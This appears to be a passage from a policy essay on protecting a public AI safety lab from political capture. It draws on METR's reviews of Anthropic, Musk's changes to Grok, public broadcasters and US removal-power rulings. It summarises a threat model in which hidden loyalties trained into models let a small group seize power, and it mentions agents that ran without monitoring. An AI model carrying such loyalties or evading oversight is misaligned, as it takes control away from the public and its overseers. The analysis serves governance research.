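METR published two more documents on 5 November, both about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself and, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), had updated the one for automated AI research since the previous report.

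The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains the most direct evidence of product pressure on what the public can read. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This may also have a safety reason, since faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous, but a company would do the same to protect its lead.

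METR could at least say that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them. Someone had to tell a newspaper before the public learned that US officials had stopped the federal testing centre's reports. Anthropic has also disclosed things that make it look bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an incident from the August report in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring.

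### Grok and its owner

Owners, as well as customers and competitors, can change a private lab's decisions. Elon Musk controls xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and Grok's political answers have changed several times in ways that matched his views.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posted about, when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing its system prompts. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered either change.

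Musk's role in July 2025 was much clearer. When Grok listed misinformation as a cause of the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk publicly apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects. The New York Times put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). It found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions but to the left on about a third, so the control was imprecise.

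It was also risky. That month xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI removed the instruction and apologised.

Neither product pressure nor political control by a government explains this well. Few business customers want a chatbot that praises Hitler. Musk was working for Trump in February, which makes that episode ambiguous, but by July he had left the government and fallen out with the president. A private owner can slant a model's politics for his own reasons, without asking a legislature or a board of civil servants. Neutrality tests may not reveal the slant. Grok 4 did well on Anthropic's test that November, so either xAI had corrected the slant or the test did not detect it.

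### Answers to the five questions

The table covers the first four questions.

| Episode | What changed | Speed | What outsiders could see | Reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | The model became more sycophantic | Two days to reach all users | The flattery, but not the testers' doubts until OpenAI described them | OpenAI began restoring the old version after three days |
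| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Took effect on publication | Both versions of the policy | None |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Three safety researchers lost their jobs | Unclear | The dismissals, but not the investigation | None |
| METR's assessment, 2026 | Anthropic removed evidence before publication | During the review | That redactions existed, but not most of their contents | None |
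| Grok, July 2025 | Many political answers moved to the right | Sometimes overnight | Musk's posts and the new answers | xAI removed one instruction within days |

None of these episodes shows a company falsifying a safety test or cancelling a safety project to make money, but outsiders would find either much harder to notice than a chatbot that flatters its users.

None of these cases involved a public legal act, and the companies mostly did not need one. Anthropic's published policy comes closest to a formal rule, but the company could rewrite it without anyone else's consent. A researcher dismissed by OpenAI can sue, but a member of the public who thinks Anthropic should have kept its promise to pause has no obvious way to challenge the decision.

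## Public broadcasters and their editorial independence

A public AI safety lab would need its government to fund it without directing its work. Several democracies have promised their public broadcasters this arrangement, in some cases for a century. Politicians have strong reasons to break that promise because voters learn about them from the news.

### What protects the BBC

The BBC's constitution is a royal charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice. The charter guarantees the BBC's independence, but only for a fixed term, currently from 2017 to the end of 2027. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the government chose 11 years to separate renewals from the political cycle, since general elections were then due every five years. But ministers write each new charter and Parliament does not have to approve it, so the government in office when one expires can change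 a great deal.

Most of the BBC's money comes from the licence fee, which households pay if they watch live television or use the BBC's streaming service. The fee raised about £3.8 billion in 2024–25. No legislature votes on this money each year, so a minister cannot cut it off in a week. But ministers do set the level of the fee. In October 2010 they froze it for six years after a few days of talks, and in 2015 they made the BBC take over the cost of free licences for people over 75. Both decisions left the BBC with less money for making programmes, although neither referred to a particular programme. *Written evidence submitted by Professor Catherine Johnson* recommended to MPs that an independent body set the fee.

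The British government appoints five of the BBC's 14 board members, including the chair. Richard Sharp, who became chair in 2021, resigned two years later after an inquiry found that he had not properly declared his part in arranging a loan for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who appointed him.

Since 2017 an outside regulator, Ofcom, has been the final judge of complaints about BBC programmes. It can fine the BBC after a broadcast but cannot vet programmes in advance. Ministers appoint Ofcom's chair too.

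### The Iraq dossier

In May 2003, weeks after the invasion of Iraq, the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan accused the British government of having "sexed up" a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The dossier claimed that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In one early-morning broadcast, Gilligan went further and said the government probably knew this claim was wrong.

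Alastair Campbell, Prime Minister Tony Blair's communications director, demanded an apology. The BBC's governors, who were then responsible for both defending the BBC and judging complaints about it, backed the story without investigating it properly. Gilligan's source, the weapons expert David Kelly, killed himself in July after his name became public.

Blair's government asked a senior judge, Lord Hutton, to investigate. In January 2004 Hutton concluded that Gilligan's gravest allegation was unfounded and that the BBC's editorial checks were defective. The BBC's chair, its director-general and Gilligan resigned within three days. Six months later a review by Lord Butler found serious weaknesses in the intelligence and criticised how the dossier had presented the 45-minute claim, so Gilligan's story was partly right despite his serious error.

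No minister cut the BBC's budget or dismissed anyone. The charter was due to expire in 2006, which gave the governors a reason to avoid a long fight, but there is no good evidence that ministers used the expiry as a threat. The next charter abolished the governors. Their double role resembled the Atomic Energy Commission's. A public lab's board would have the same problem if it had to both defend the lab's safety tests to ministers and decide whether those tests were sound.

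### The crisis of November 2025

In October 2024 the BBC broadcast a documentary that joined two parts of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, nearly an hour apart, making him appear to urge violence directly. Michael Prescott, a former adviser on the BBC's editorial standards, criticised the edit in a memo to the board, along with other coverage he considered biased. The Daily Telegraph obtained the memo a year after the broadcast. The director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November 2025, as reported in Axios' *BBC leaders resign after Trump documentary edit backlash* (2025).

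The BBC apologised for the misleading edit, but people disagree about why the error led to the departure of its two most senior news executives. Two BBC journalists told Reuters they had been told that news executives wanted to apologise and that the board stopped them (Holton, Sandle and Tabahriti). They also pointed to Robbie Gibb, a government-appointed board member who had been Conservative prime minister Theresa May's communications director. Barnett (2025), in *The political meddling that led to BBC crisis*, blames the paralysis on the political appointees, particularly Gibb.

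The chair, Samir Shah, said the board had wanted time to respond and had not blocked an apology. He called talk of a coup "fanciful". Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the board discussed in private. If Barnett is right, though, the influence came from a government that had lost power 16 months earlier. Labour was in office, but Gibb still had his seat. Fixed terms protect board members from removal by a new government, including members the previous government chose for their politics.

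Pressure also came from abroad when Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion, roughly twice its annual income from the licence fee. According to the Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026), a federal judge in Florida dismissed a claim under a state law on unfair business practices in November 2026 but let the defamation claim go forward. The judge did not rule on the merits of the defamation claim. Even if the BBC wins, it will have spent licence payers' money on its legal defence.

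### Rewriting the charter

All this happened while ministers were deciding the BBC's future, because its next charter is due to take effect in 2028. The government opened the charter review in December 2025 with the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Britain's Story* (2025), a consultation paper whose questions included whether ministers should keep their role in board appointments.

A House of Commons committee called on 1 October 2026 for an end to political appointments at the BBC and for a permanent charter, with public consultation every ten years, according to UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026). The think tank Demos goes further in *Cross-party MPs back a stronger, more independent BBC* (2026). It proposes a "public lock", under which any change that threatened the BBC's future would need supermajorities in all four UK legislatures and deliberation by a citizens'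 assembly. The lock would stop a hostile minister, but it could also block sensible reform of a badly run broadcaster.

Removing the end date from the BBC's Charter would still leave ministers with plenty of power. According to Seenit's *BBC Charter Review 2026*, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy has said her changes will not end the periodic renegotiation of the BBC's structure and funding. The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* objects that ministers would keep this power, and adds that they tend to announce major decisions in the press before anyone has debated them.

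The government has also proposed giving the BBC a new purpose, to promote economic growth. A House of Lords committee warned in September that this risked "mission drift" and could push the BBC towards generic programmes that are easier to export (UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026)). A government would probably ask a safety lab to promote growth too. If that goal were in the lab's founding document, a minister could cite it every time the lab's researchers wanted to delay a model.

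Corrigan (2026), in *Could a 'YouTube tax' extend licence fee to streaming services?*, reported that ministers would publish their plans before Christmas. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs he had not decided how to change the licence fee. By then a petition against one rumoured option, charging people who use streaming services, had about 600,000 signatures, according to Hibbs (2026), in *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*.

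A lab could not copy the BBC's funding closely, because frontier training costs have risen too fast for anyone to set a sensible budget ten years ahead.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

The US Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 as a private non-profit body to keep politicians from influencing programmes. The CPB passed federal money to more than 1,500 local stations and to the networks NPR and PBS, and ran no stations itself.

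The US Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 forbade federal officials to exercise any "direction, supervision, or control" over public broadcasting. The president chose the board of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) with the Senate's consent, but no more than five of its nine members could belong to one party. From the mid-1970s Congress also approved CPB's money two years ahead, so that politicians angry about a programme could not retaliate in the next budget.

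These protections lasted for half a century and then failed within three months. In April 2025 Trump fired three of CPB's board members, who argued in court that he had no power to do so (Fortune). In May he ordered CPB to stop funding NPR and PBS. In June he asked Congress to rescind the $1.07 billion set aside for CPB over the next two financial years. The Senate agreed by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213, and Trump signed the law on 24 July. Advance funding had delayed the effect of ordinary budget votes, but a rescission could cancel money already approved for future years.

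A week later, CPB told its staff that it would close, according to Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding* (2025). Its board voted unanimously in December to dissolve it and announced the result in January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026). The board could have kept CPB as an empty shell, but MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) quotes its leaders' view that closing would protect the integrity of public media. Had CPB survived, a president could eventually have filled its board with his own people, who would have inherited its name and legal powers.

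Supporters of the cut had a reasonable case, since taxpayers were funding news that many of them considered partisan. Uri Berliner, then a senior editor at NPR, wrote in 2024 that he had found 87 registered Democrats and no Republicans in editorial jobs at its Washington headquarters. Congress voted on the record, and no citizen has a right to a subsidised radio station. By the definitions used for the other cases, the procedure was democratically accountable. The purpose is more doubtful, because the 1967 law existed to stop politicians from using money to punish content they disliked, and Trump openly gave bias as his reason.

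NPR and PBS survived because most of their income came from sources other than the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB). Small rural stations, some of which relied on CPB for more than half of their budgets, were in much more danger.

### Voice of America

Voice of America (VOA) has weaker protection than CPB had because it is part of the government. It began broadcasting to Nazi-occupied Europe in 1942 and reached more than 360 million people a week by 2025, according to official estimates. Its legal charter requires accurate and objective news, but also requires VOA to present US policy clearly, which it traditionally did in labelled editorials.

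A legal "firewall" is supposed to keep officials out of the newsroom, and Congress has strengthened it once. In 2020 the head of Voice of America's parent agency fired the heads of several networks, and senators from both parties objected. Congress responded by creating a separate seven-member board, balanced between the parties, and requiring a majority of its members to approve the hiring or firing of any network head (Pillard 2026, *Abramowitz v. Lake*).

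Trump fired six of the board's seven members when he returned to office in January 2025. On 14 March he ordered the parent agency of Voice of America (VOA) to cut itself back to the legal minimum, and officials put about 1,300 VOA employees on leave almost at once. In July they told VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, to accept a management job in Greenville, North Carolina, or lose his post. He refused, and they tried to dismiss him without the board's approval. The board could not have approved the dismissal because it no longer had enough members to vote.

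Abramowitz won in the trial court that August, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision on 10 November 2026. The appeals court also held that the approval rule did not violate the president's constitutional powers. Officials could not lawfully remove him without the board's approval, even though the board was empty. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write similar protection into a lab's founding law. But although Abramowitz kept his title, the organisation under him almost disappeared.

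In March 2026 Judge Royce Lamberth held that Kari Lake, the official who had carried out the cuts, had never lawfully led the agency, and he ordered 1,042 employees back to work. Two weeks later appeals judges suspended the return-to-work order (Associated Press' *Appeals court suspends order for Voice of America employees to return* (2026)). According to The Washington Times (2026), Congress had funded VOA and its staff were receiving their salaries, but the administration would not let them work.

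By October 2026, Voice of America (VOA) was broadcasting in eight languages, down from 49. English was not one of the eight, according to Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, a record kept by campaigners for the network. Congress had given VOA's parent agency $653 million for the year, and in September Judge Lamberth was still asking how much of it the agency had spent. A report by the State Department's inspector general found that officials had made most of the cuts within one day, which it called unprecedented in the federal government.

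The content of the remaining broadcasts also changed. NPR's *Voice of America staffers sue, alleging Kari Lake put on propaganda* (2026) describes an hour-long Persian-language programme that praised Trump's first year back in office and featured an appearance by Lake. Four journalists allege in a lawsuit that officials stopped staff from reporting support for the late Shah's son during protests in Iran. The government has asked the court to dismiss their case. If they are right, officials removed most of the people who would have objected before changing the content. A minister could do the same to a lab by suspending the team that checks a model for political bias and then retraining the model.

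### Poland changes its broadcaster twice

Polish politicians went further and passed a law to change who ran their own country's public broadcasters. The Law and Justice party won the election of October 2015, and its majority in the lower house passed a short media law on 30 December. The law ended the terms of the managers and supervisory boards of TVP, the public television company, and of public radio. It let the treasury minister choose their replacements. President Andrzej Duda signed it on 7 January 2016, and the next day the minister put Jacek Kurski, a former Law and Justice politician, in charge of TVP.

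A second law in June 2016 gave the appointments to a new National Media Council, with three members elected by the lower house and two chosen by the president from the opposition's candidates. This gave the opposition seats, but the governing party could always win votes three to two. In December the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament had wrongly excluded the existing broadcasting council, which the constitution protects, from these decisions, but the government left the new system in place.

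More than 200 journalists lost their jobs or left in the first year or so. International observers concluded that TVP had acted as a campaign tool for Duda in the 2020 presidential election. Earlier that year parliament had given public broadcasters about 2 billion złoty (roughly $500 million). The captured organisation therefore got more money, and an observer who looked only for budget cuts would have missed the capture.

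Donald Tusk's coalition won the 2023 election, but President Duda could still veto a new media law, so Culture Minister Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz used company law instead. Acting for the state as TVP's only shareholder, he dismissed its management in December and took its news channel off the air. When Duda vetoed the broadcasters' funding, Sienkiewicz put the companies into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them. Even Polish human rights lawyers who had criticised TVP for years doubted that this was legal.

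TVP's news became less one-sided, but the broadcaster was no better protected from ministers. A minister votes the shares of a state-owned company, so the company is less independent of government than it looks. If a government set up a public AI lab as a company, the founding law would have to limit the minister's powers as shareholder to protect the lab's independence.

### Do protective rules work?

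Poland's rules failed, but Chris Hanretty found that public broadcasters with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent. In *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (2010), he compared 36 broadcasters using a method borrowed from research on central banks. He measured independence by how often each broadcaster's chief executive was replaced, and how often this happened soon after a change of government.

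In *Funding Democracy* (2021), Timothy Neff and Victor Pickard collected data on public media in 33 countries and compared it with the Economist Intelligence Unit's scores for the health of each democracy. High, secure funding and strong structural protection for independence were each associated with healthier democracies. Spending ranged from about $142 per person a year in Germany to about $3 in the United States.

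Neither study can show that the rules caused the independence. Politicians who already respect journalists are more likely to pass laws that protect them, and a healthy democracy may produce good public media rather than result from it. Neff and Pickard also measure the health of a country's whole democracy, which depends on much more than television. Hanretty's measure doesn't detect a boss who obeys the government and stays in the job. Kurski, for example, ran TVP for most of six years, so its leadership would have looked fairly stable after his appointment.

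In a later book on six European broadcasters, Hanretty also stresses journalists' professional standards. A reporter who refuses to read out a minister's script can appeal to rules that most colleagues accept. AI research is a much younger profession, and researchers do not yet agree on which instructions from a sponsor they should refuse.

### How far the comparison goes

TVP's bias was easy to document because anyone could record the evening news and count the minutes given to each candidate. Most of an AI lab's work is not public. If an official had a safety test dropped from a report before publication, or documents about a border dispute removed from the training data, outsiders would have nothing to record. Researchers could test a public model for slant by asking it thousands of questions, as they have done with Chinese models, but they could not test an unreleased one this way.

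Broadcasters also have millions of users who notice when a service disappears. Closing a team that studies deception in AI models would be unlikely to prompt a petition with 600,000 signatures.

A public broadcaster also costs less than a frontier AI lab. CPB's $535 million a year would pay for about five days of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, and the BBC's licence income is less than half the annual cost of the proposed European laboratory. A government that wanted to save money or spend it elsewhere would gain more by cutting a lab's funding than a broadcaster's.

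The difference in military value between broadcasters and frontier labs matters more. Governments have overridden broadcasters' independence for security reasons even when the broadcaster had little military value. In October 1988 the British government banned the BBC and its competitors from broadcasting the voices of people speaking for 11 Northern Irish organisations, including Sinn Féin, then a legal party with an elected MP. The ban lasted until 1994, and broadcasters hired actors to read the words. A frontier lab's models could find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so ministers would have a much stronger reason to take control of the lab in a crisis, and they could classify the order.

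A government-funded lab that published papers on deception in models and offered no public chatbot would annoy politicians much less often than a public broadcaster does, because politicians appear on the news every day and care about their coverage. If the lab released a chatbot that millions of people asked about elections, it would face the same pressure as the BBC over how it presents politicians, in addition to its existing problems.

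### Answers to the five questions

The BBC lost senior leaders in two crises, though there is no proof that a minister changed a particular report. The US Corporation for Public Broadcasting closed. Voice of America (VOA) and Poland's TVP lost many of their journalists, and the content of TVP's news clearly changed. The evidence about VOA's content is good for its Persian service and more limited for its other services.

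Outsiders could see most of the results on air, and the votes and dismissals were public, but they could not see what the BBC's board discussed in private or who gave which instructions at VOA.

| Case | Speed | Reversal | Legal form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC, 2004 | Three resignations within three days of Hutton's report | None | A public inquiry, after informal pressure |
| BBC, 2025 | Resignations within a week of the leak | None | No legal act by the British government |
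| CPB, 2025 | About seven weeks from Trump's request to the law | None | Statute |
| VOA, 2025 | Most cuts within a day | Partial; eight of 49 languages on air after 19 months | Executive order, then actions that judges found unlawful |
| TVP, 2015–16 | Nine days from the lower house's vote to a new chief | After eight years, by disputed means | Statute |

The two statutes did the most lasting damage. Judges could rule against the officials who tried to remove Voice of America's director because Congress had specified who could do so. They had no comparable rule to enforce against Congress when it took back the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's money.

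## Telling democratic accountability from political capture, and the legal protections available

The US Congress voted in public and within its powers to rescind funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, and people still disagree about whether it should have. A publicly funded AI safety lab would cause similar arguments. How much protection the lab should have from politicians depends on which of its decisions they are entitled to make.

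### Should a public lab obey elected officials?

The usual argument for political control runs like this:

1. Frontier AI affects everyone.
2. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
3. Elected officials are the means by which people have that say.
4. A public lab should therefore do what elected officials tell it to do.

Frontier AI probably affects everyone, but many of a lab's decisions don't. If the lab releases a model that helps people write computer viruses, a hospital that never used the model may have to cancel operations. But nobody outside the lab will notice if a researcher picks one method of detecting deception over another. So the case for public control is strong for releases and for how much risk to accept, and weaker for experiments.

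The political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in a 2007 article that if people should have a say in what affects them, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. A model trained in Texas affects people in Nairobi, so this principle would give them a say in it, yet they cannot vote for the American president. A supporter of national control could instead argue that taxpayers should control what they pay for. That principle is sensible, but it is not specific to AI and would give ministers the same power over any other research they fund, including botany.

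Elections also give the public only a crude say, because a voter chooses one candidate for thousands of issues. If a lab's founding law, written by elected legislators, requires it to publish its tests and a minister forbids it, "obey elected officials" doesn't settle whether the lab should publish. Tan and colleagues count universities and non-profit organisations among the institutions that are accountable to the public. Voters cannot dismiss a university's president, so this classification makes sense only if an institution can answer to the public in other ways, such as through a published purpose and open accounts.

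Defenders of political control argue that experts who don't answer to politicians are accountable to nobody. Chief Justice John Roberts made a subtler argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss officials. He wrote that independent agencies are insulated from the president but "not from politics", because Congress gains influence over an agency when the president loses it. He added that voters find it harder to know whom to blame when several people share power. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission supports his point about Congress, since the congressional committee that oversaw it was one of nuclear power's keenest promoters. His point about blame is less convincing for a lab that does secret work, because if a president can replace the director with a phone call, voters may never learn that he did anything they could blame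 him for.

The biggest gap in the argument for political control is that it doesn't show why having a say over a lab should include giving it orders. Voters elect the people who decide whether to fund unemployment statistics, but they don't want those people to decide what the figures are. In August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it published weak job figures, which he called rigged without giving evidence. A safety lab's test results are more like those figures than like a policy. Voters need accurate results to judge whether the government is handling AI well, so an official who can alter the results weakens the accountability that justified political control.

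Politicians have a good claim to set the lab's purpose, its total budget and the level of risk it may take, but a poor claim to decide what its tests found. The choice of research topics is harder to assign, because an official who can cancel a study of bias or deception can avoid an unwelcome result without altering any data.

### The danger of giving one government control

Other people start from the same premise, that frontier AI matters to everyone, and conclude that no single government should control it.

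In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. A head of state could replace many of these people with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone in charge of an AI project could train hidden loyalties into models that the army later relies on. A few officials could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or strategy. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so their argument depends on reasoning about future systems. But a frontier lab that took orders from one president would make most of these steps easier.

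The lab should still answer to someone. Davidson and colleagues worry about the heads of AI projects as well as heads of state, and a director whom no one could dismiss would be an obvious candidate to build a hidden loyalty into a model. Their remedies are mostly meant to stop any one person from acting alone. They want projects to audit models for secret loyalties and share access with several institutions, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. A public AI safety lab would be well placed to do the audits, provided that the people it might implicate could not edit its reports.

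Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes nationalising AI companies, mainly on economic grounds. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" forms such as buying shares or taking part of the profits. He argues that in either case officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and competition would no longer reveal which ones work. He would deal with AI's risks through broad taxes or general regulation.

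This is a good argument against a state monopoly. A public safety lab working alongside private companies would not replace competition, though it would take some engineers and chips that companies want. Soft nationalisation is a more realistic threat to the lab. Thierer cites reports that senior US officials held early talks about acquiring shares in companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. If the government owned part of OpenAI, a critical report from the government's own lab would cost the Treasury money.

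*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) applies public choice economics, which studies officials and lobbyists as people with their own incentives, to a central AI regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lobby the regulator to slow down AI or make it less useful, and Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. He also expects Congress to underfund the regulator even if both parties support it. His example is the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has bipartisan backing but too little money and outdated computer systems.

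Ball wants the government to license several competing private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball recognises that certifiers might compete by being lenient, and proposes government oversight to prevent this.

A lab without regulatory powers would attract much less lobbying than the office Ball describes. But his warning about money applies fully to the lab, because a frontier lab would cost far more than an export control office.

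### Four tests of a political order

Since politicians should control some of a lab's decisions, outsiders need a way to tell acceptable orders from capture. Four questions can help even when an official's motive is unclear:

- **Public order.** Can people outside the government find out that the order exists?
- **Stated reason.** Did the official give a reason that someone could check?
- **Equal application.** Does the official treat similar cases alike, whoever benefits?
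- **Appeal.** Can the lab ask someone independent to overturn the order?

The 2026 halt on the American testing centre's reports was neither public nor officially explained, so it does badly. Other orders are less clear.

Suppose a lab discovers that a popular model from a domestic company can help a stranger take over the software that runs dialysis machines. The security minister orders the lab to keep this secret for six months. The company is the largest employer in the minister's constituency and says it needs that long to retrain the model.

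The minister cannot publish the full order without helping attackers, but she announces that it exists, cites the law she used and gives its expiry date. This is about as open as she can be with the public. She gives her full reasons to a parliamentary committee with security clearance. Hospitals need eight weeks to install a patch, which justifies the first eight weeks of the order well, but the other four months mostly help the company.

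Suppose the lab has previously found eight equally dangerous flaws, three in domestic models and five in foreign ones, and ministers delayed the reports on all three domestic models and one foreign model. This looks like favouritism, but eight reports are too few to rule out chance. Of the 70 ways to choose four reports out of eight, five include all three domestic ones, so chance alone would produce this pattern about 7% of the time. The lab would need to keep a public register of delays for many years before anyone could be confident.

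The lab appeals to a panel of judges with security clearance, who cut the delay to eight weeks. Without the appeal, two months of the delay would have protected patients and the other four would have protected a company's sales, so the minister's supporters and critics could each have described part of the order accurately.

These tests work best on informal pressure. They are much less useful against a legislature that acts openly by statute, as with the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and Poland's TVP. Such a legislature can also rewrite the rules on appeals. A lab facing this kind of capture needs protections that are slow or difficult to remove.

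### Six protections compared

| Protection | What it mainly limits | How politicians can get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed terms, with removal only for cause | Dismissals | Persuade a court to strike the rule down, or wait for terms to end |
| Multi-year money or an endowment | Budget cuts | Cancel unspent money by law |
| Separate legal body | Direct orders | Use their votes as owner, or withhold funds |
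| International treaty body | Control by one government | Leave, and take their contribution with them |
| Duty to publish | Secrecy | Classify the findings |
| Outside review | Altered results and unannounced changes of mission | Replace the reviewers or cut off their access |

### Removal only for cause after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A fixed term offers little protection if a president can end it early. McEntarfer served about a year and a half of a four-year term. For most of the past century, Congress protected the heads of some agencies by letting presidents remove them only for a specific cause.

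The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, was the model. Its commissioners served seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the same protection.

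On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss officials who use that power on his behalf when he loses confidence in them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States, all of which Roberts considered executive. Justice Neil Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, writing that the idea of neutral technical experts running such agencies had come to look "quaint", as quoted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*.

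Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by two colleagues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she objected that the Constitution does not mention removal, that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887, and that the ruling would cause "chaos" because it left many questions open. Presidents can probably now dismiss the leaders of dozens of agencies at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) gives the examples of agencies that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe toys.

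The rule might not apply to a research lab. Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power and noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and pointed out that Congress had also chartered Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts. A lab that only trained models, tested them and published the results would resemble a university more than the FTC.

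The lab would lose much of this argument if Congress gave it strong powers. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate against private parties. A lab that could force companies to hand over their models would probably be using executive power, and one that worked on weapons would be doing work close to the core of the president's job. Congress may have to choose between giving the lab such powers and making its director hard to dismiss.

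Congress could instead make the lab part of its own staff, because Roberts accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. A similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, advised Congress on science from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it without any president's involvement.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the Supreme Court made one exception, protecting the governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), five justices held that he needed a sufficient cause and first had to give her notice and a chance to answer. The justices did not decide whether the allegations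 were true or whether they justified removal.

The majority based the exception on history: the first Congress set up a national bank that was largely free of presidential control, and the justices saw the Federal Reserve as its successor. An AI laboratory has no such precedent, so this reasoning would not protect one. Congress could not easily protect a laboratory by placing it under the Federal Reserve either. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) quotes the Court's warning that Congress may not give the central bank new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

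Congress still has some weaker options, such as requiring Senate approval of a director, or a quorum or supermajority for board decisions. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. A lab's founders could reduce this problem by requiring board approval only for changes, such as dismissing the chief scientist or rewriting the model's charter. If a president then fired half of the board, the staff could keep working and publishing under the existing rules. After *Slaughter*, Voice of America's director won in court partly because of a similar approval rule. But that case concerned an official whom the president does not appoint, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far Congress may protect such officials.

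### Health agencies without protection

Without such a rule, a government can replace scientific leaders quickly, as happened at the American health agencies. Susan Monarez became director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at the end of July 2025, and the White House announced her dismissal on 27 August. She told a Senate committee that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had demanded that she approve vaccine recommendations in advance, whatever the evidence, and dismiss career scientists without cause. Kennedy denied demanding advance approval and said he had lost trust in her. Several senior CDC officials resigned in protest.

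Under a recent law, Monarez was the first CDC director to need the Senate's approval, but senators could not decide how long she kept the job. Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, became acting director. In February 2026 he left too, and Jay Bhattacharya took over as acting director while still running the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Lower-ranking officials were also at risk. Jeanne Marrazzo, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, lost her job about a month after she filed a whistleblower complaint. The government had already put her on leave that April, so the complaint cannot explain the whole dispute.

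A new administration is entitled to its own health policy, and voters knew Kennedy's views on vaccines before he took office. But if Monarez's account is right, he wanted her to endorse scientific advice before she had seen it, which is close to dictating the unemployment rate. None of these officials was protected by a rule against removal without cause, so their cases cannot show whether such a rule would have kept them in their jobs. The cases do suggest that the director of an AI lab without that protection should expect to be removed after a serious disagreement with a minister.

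### What central banks gain from independence

Central banks are the best-studied example of giving experts power that politicians would like to use. A government facing an election may want lower interest rates, because people borrow and hire more for a while and prices rise only later. If people expect this, workers demand higher wages and shops raise prices in advance, and the country gets the inflation without any lasting gain in jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that a promise of restraint is not believable if the person who makes it will later have good reason to break it. A central banker who does not face elections can make the promise more credibly.

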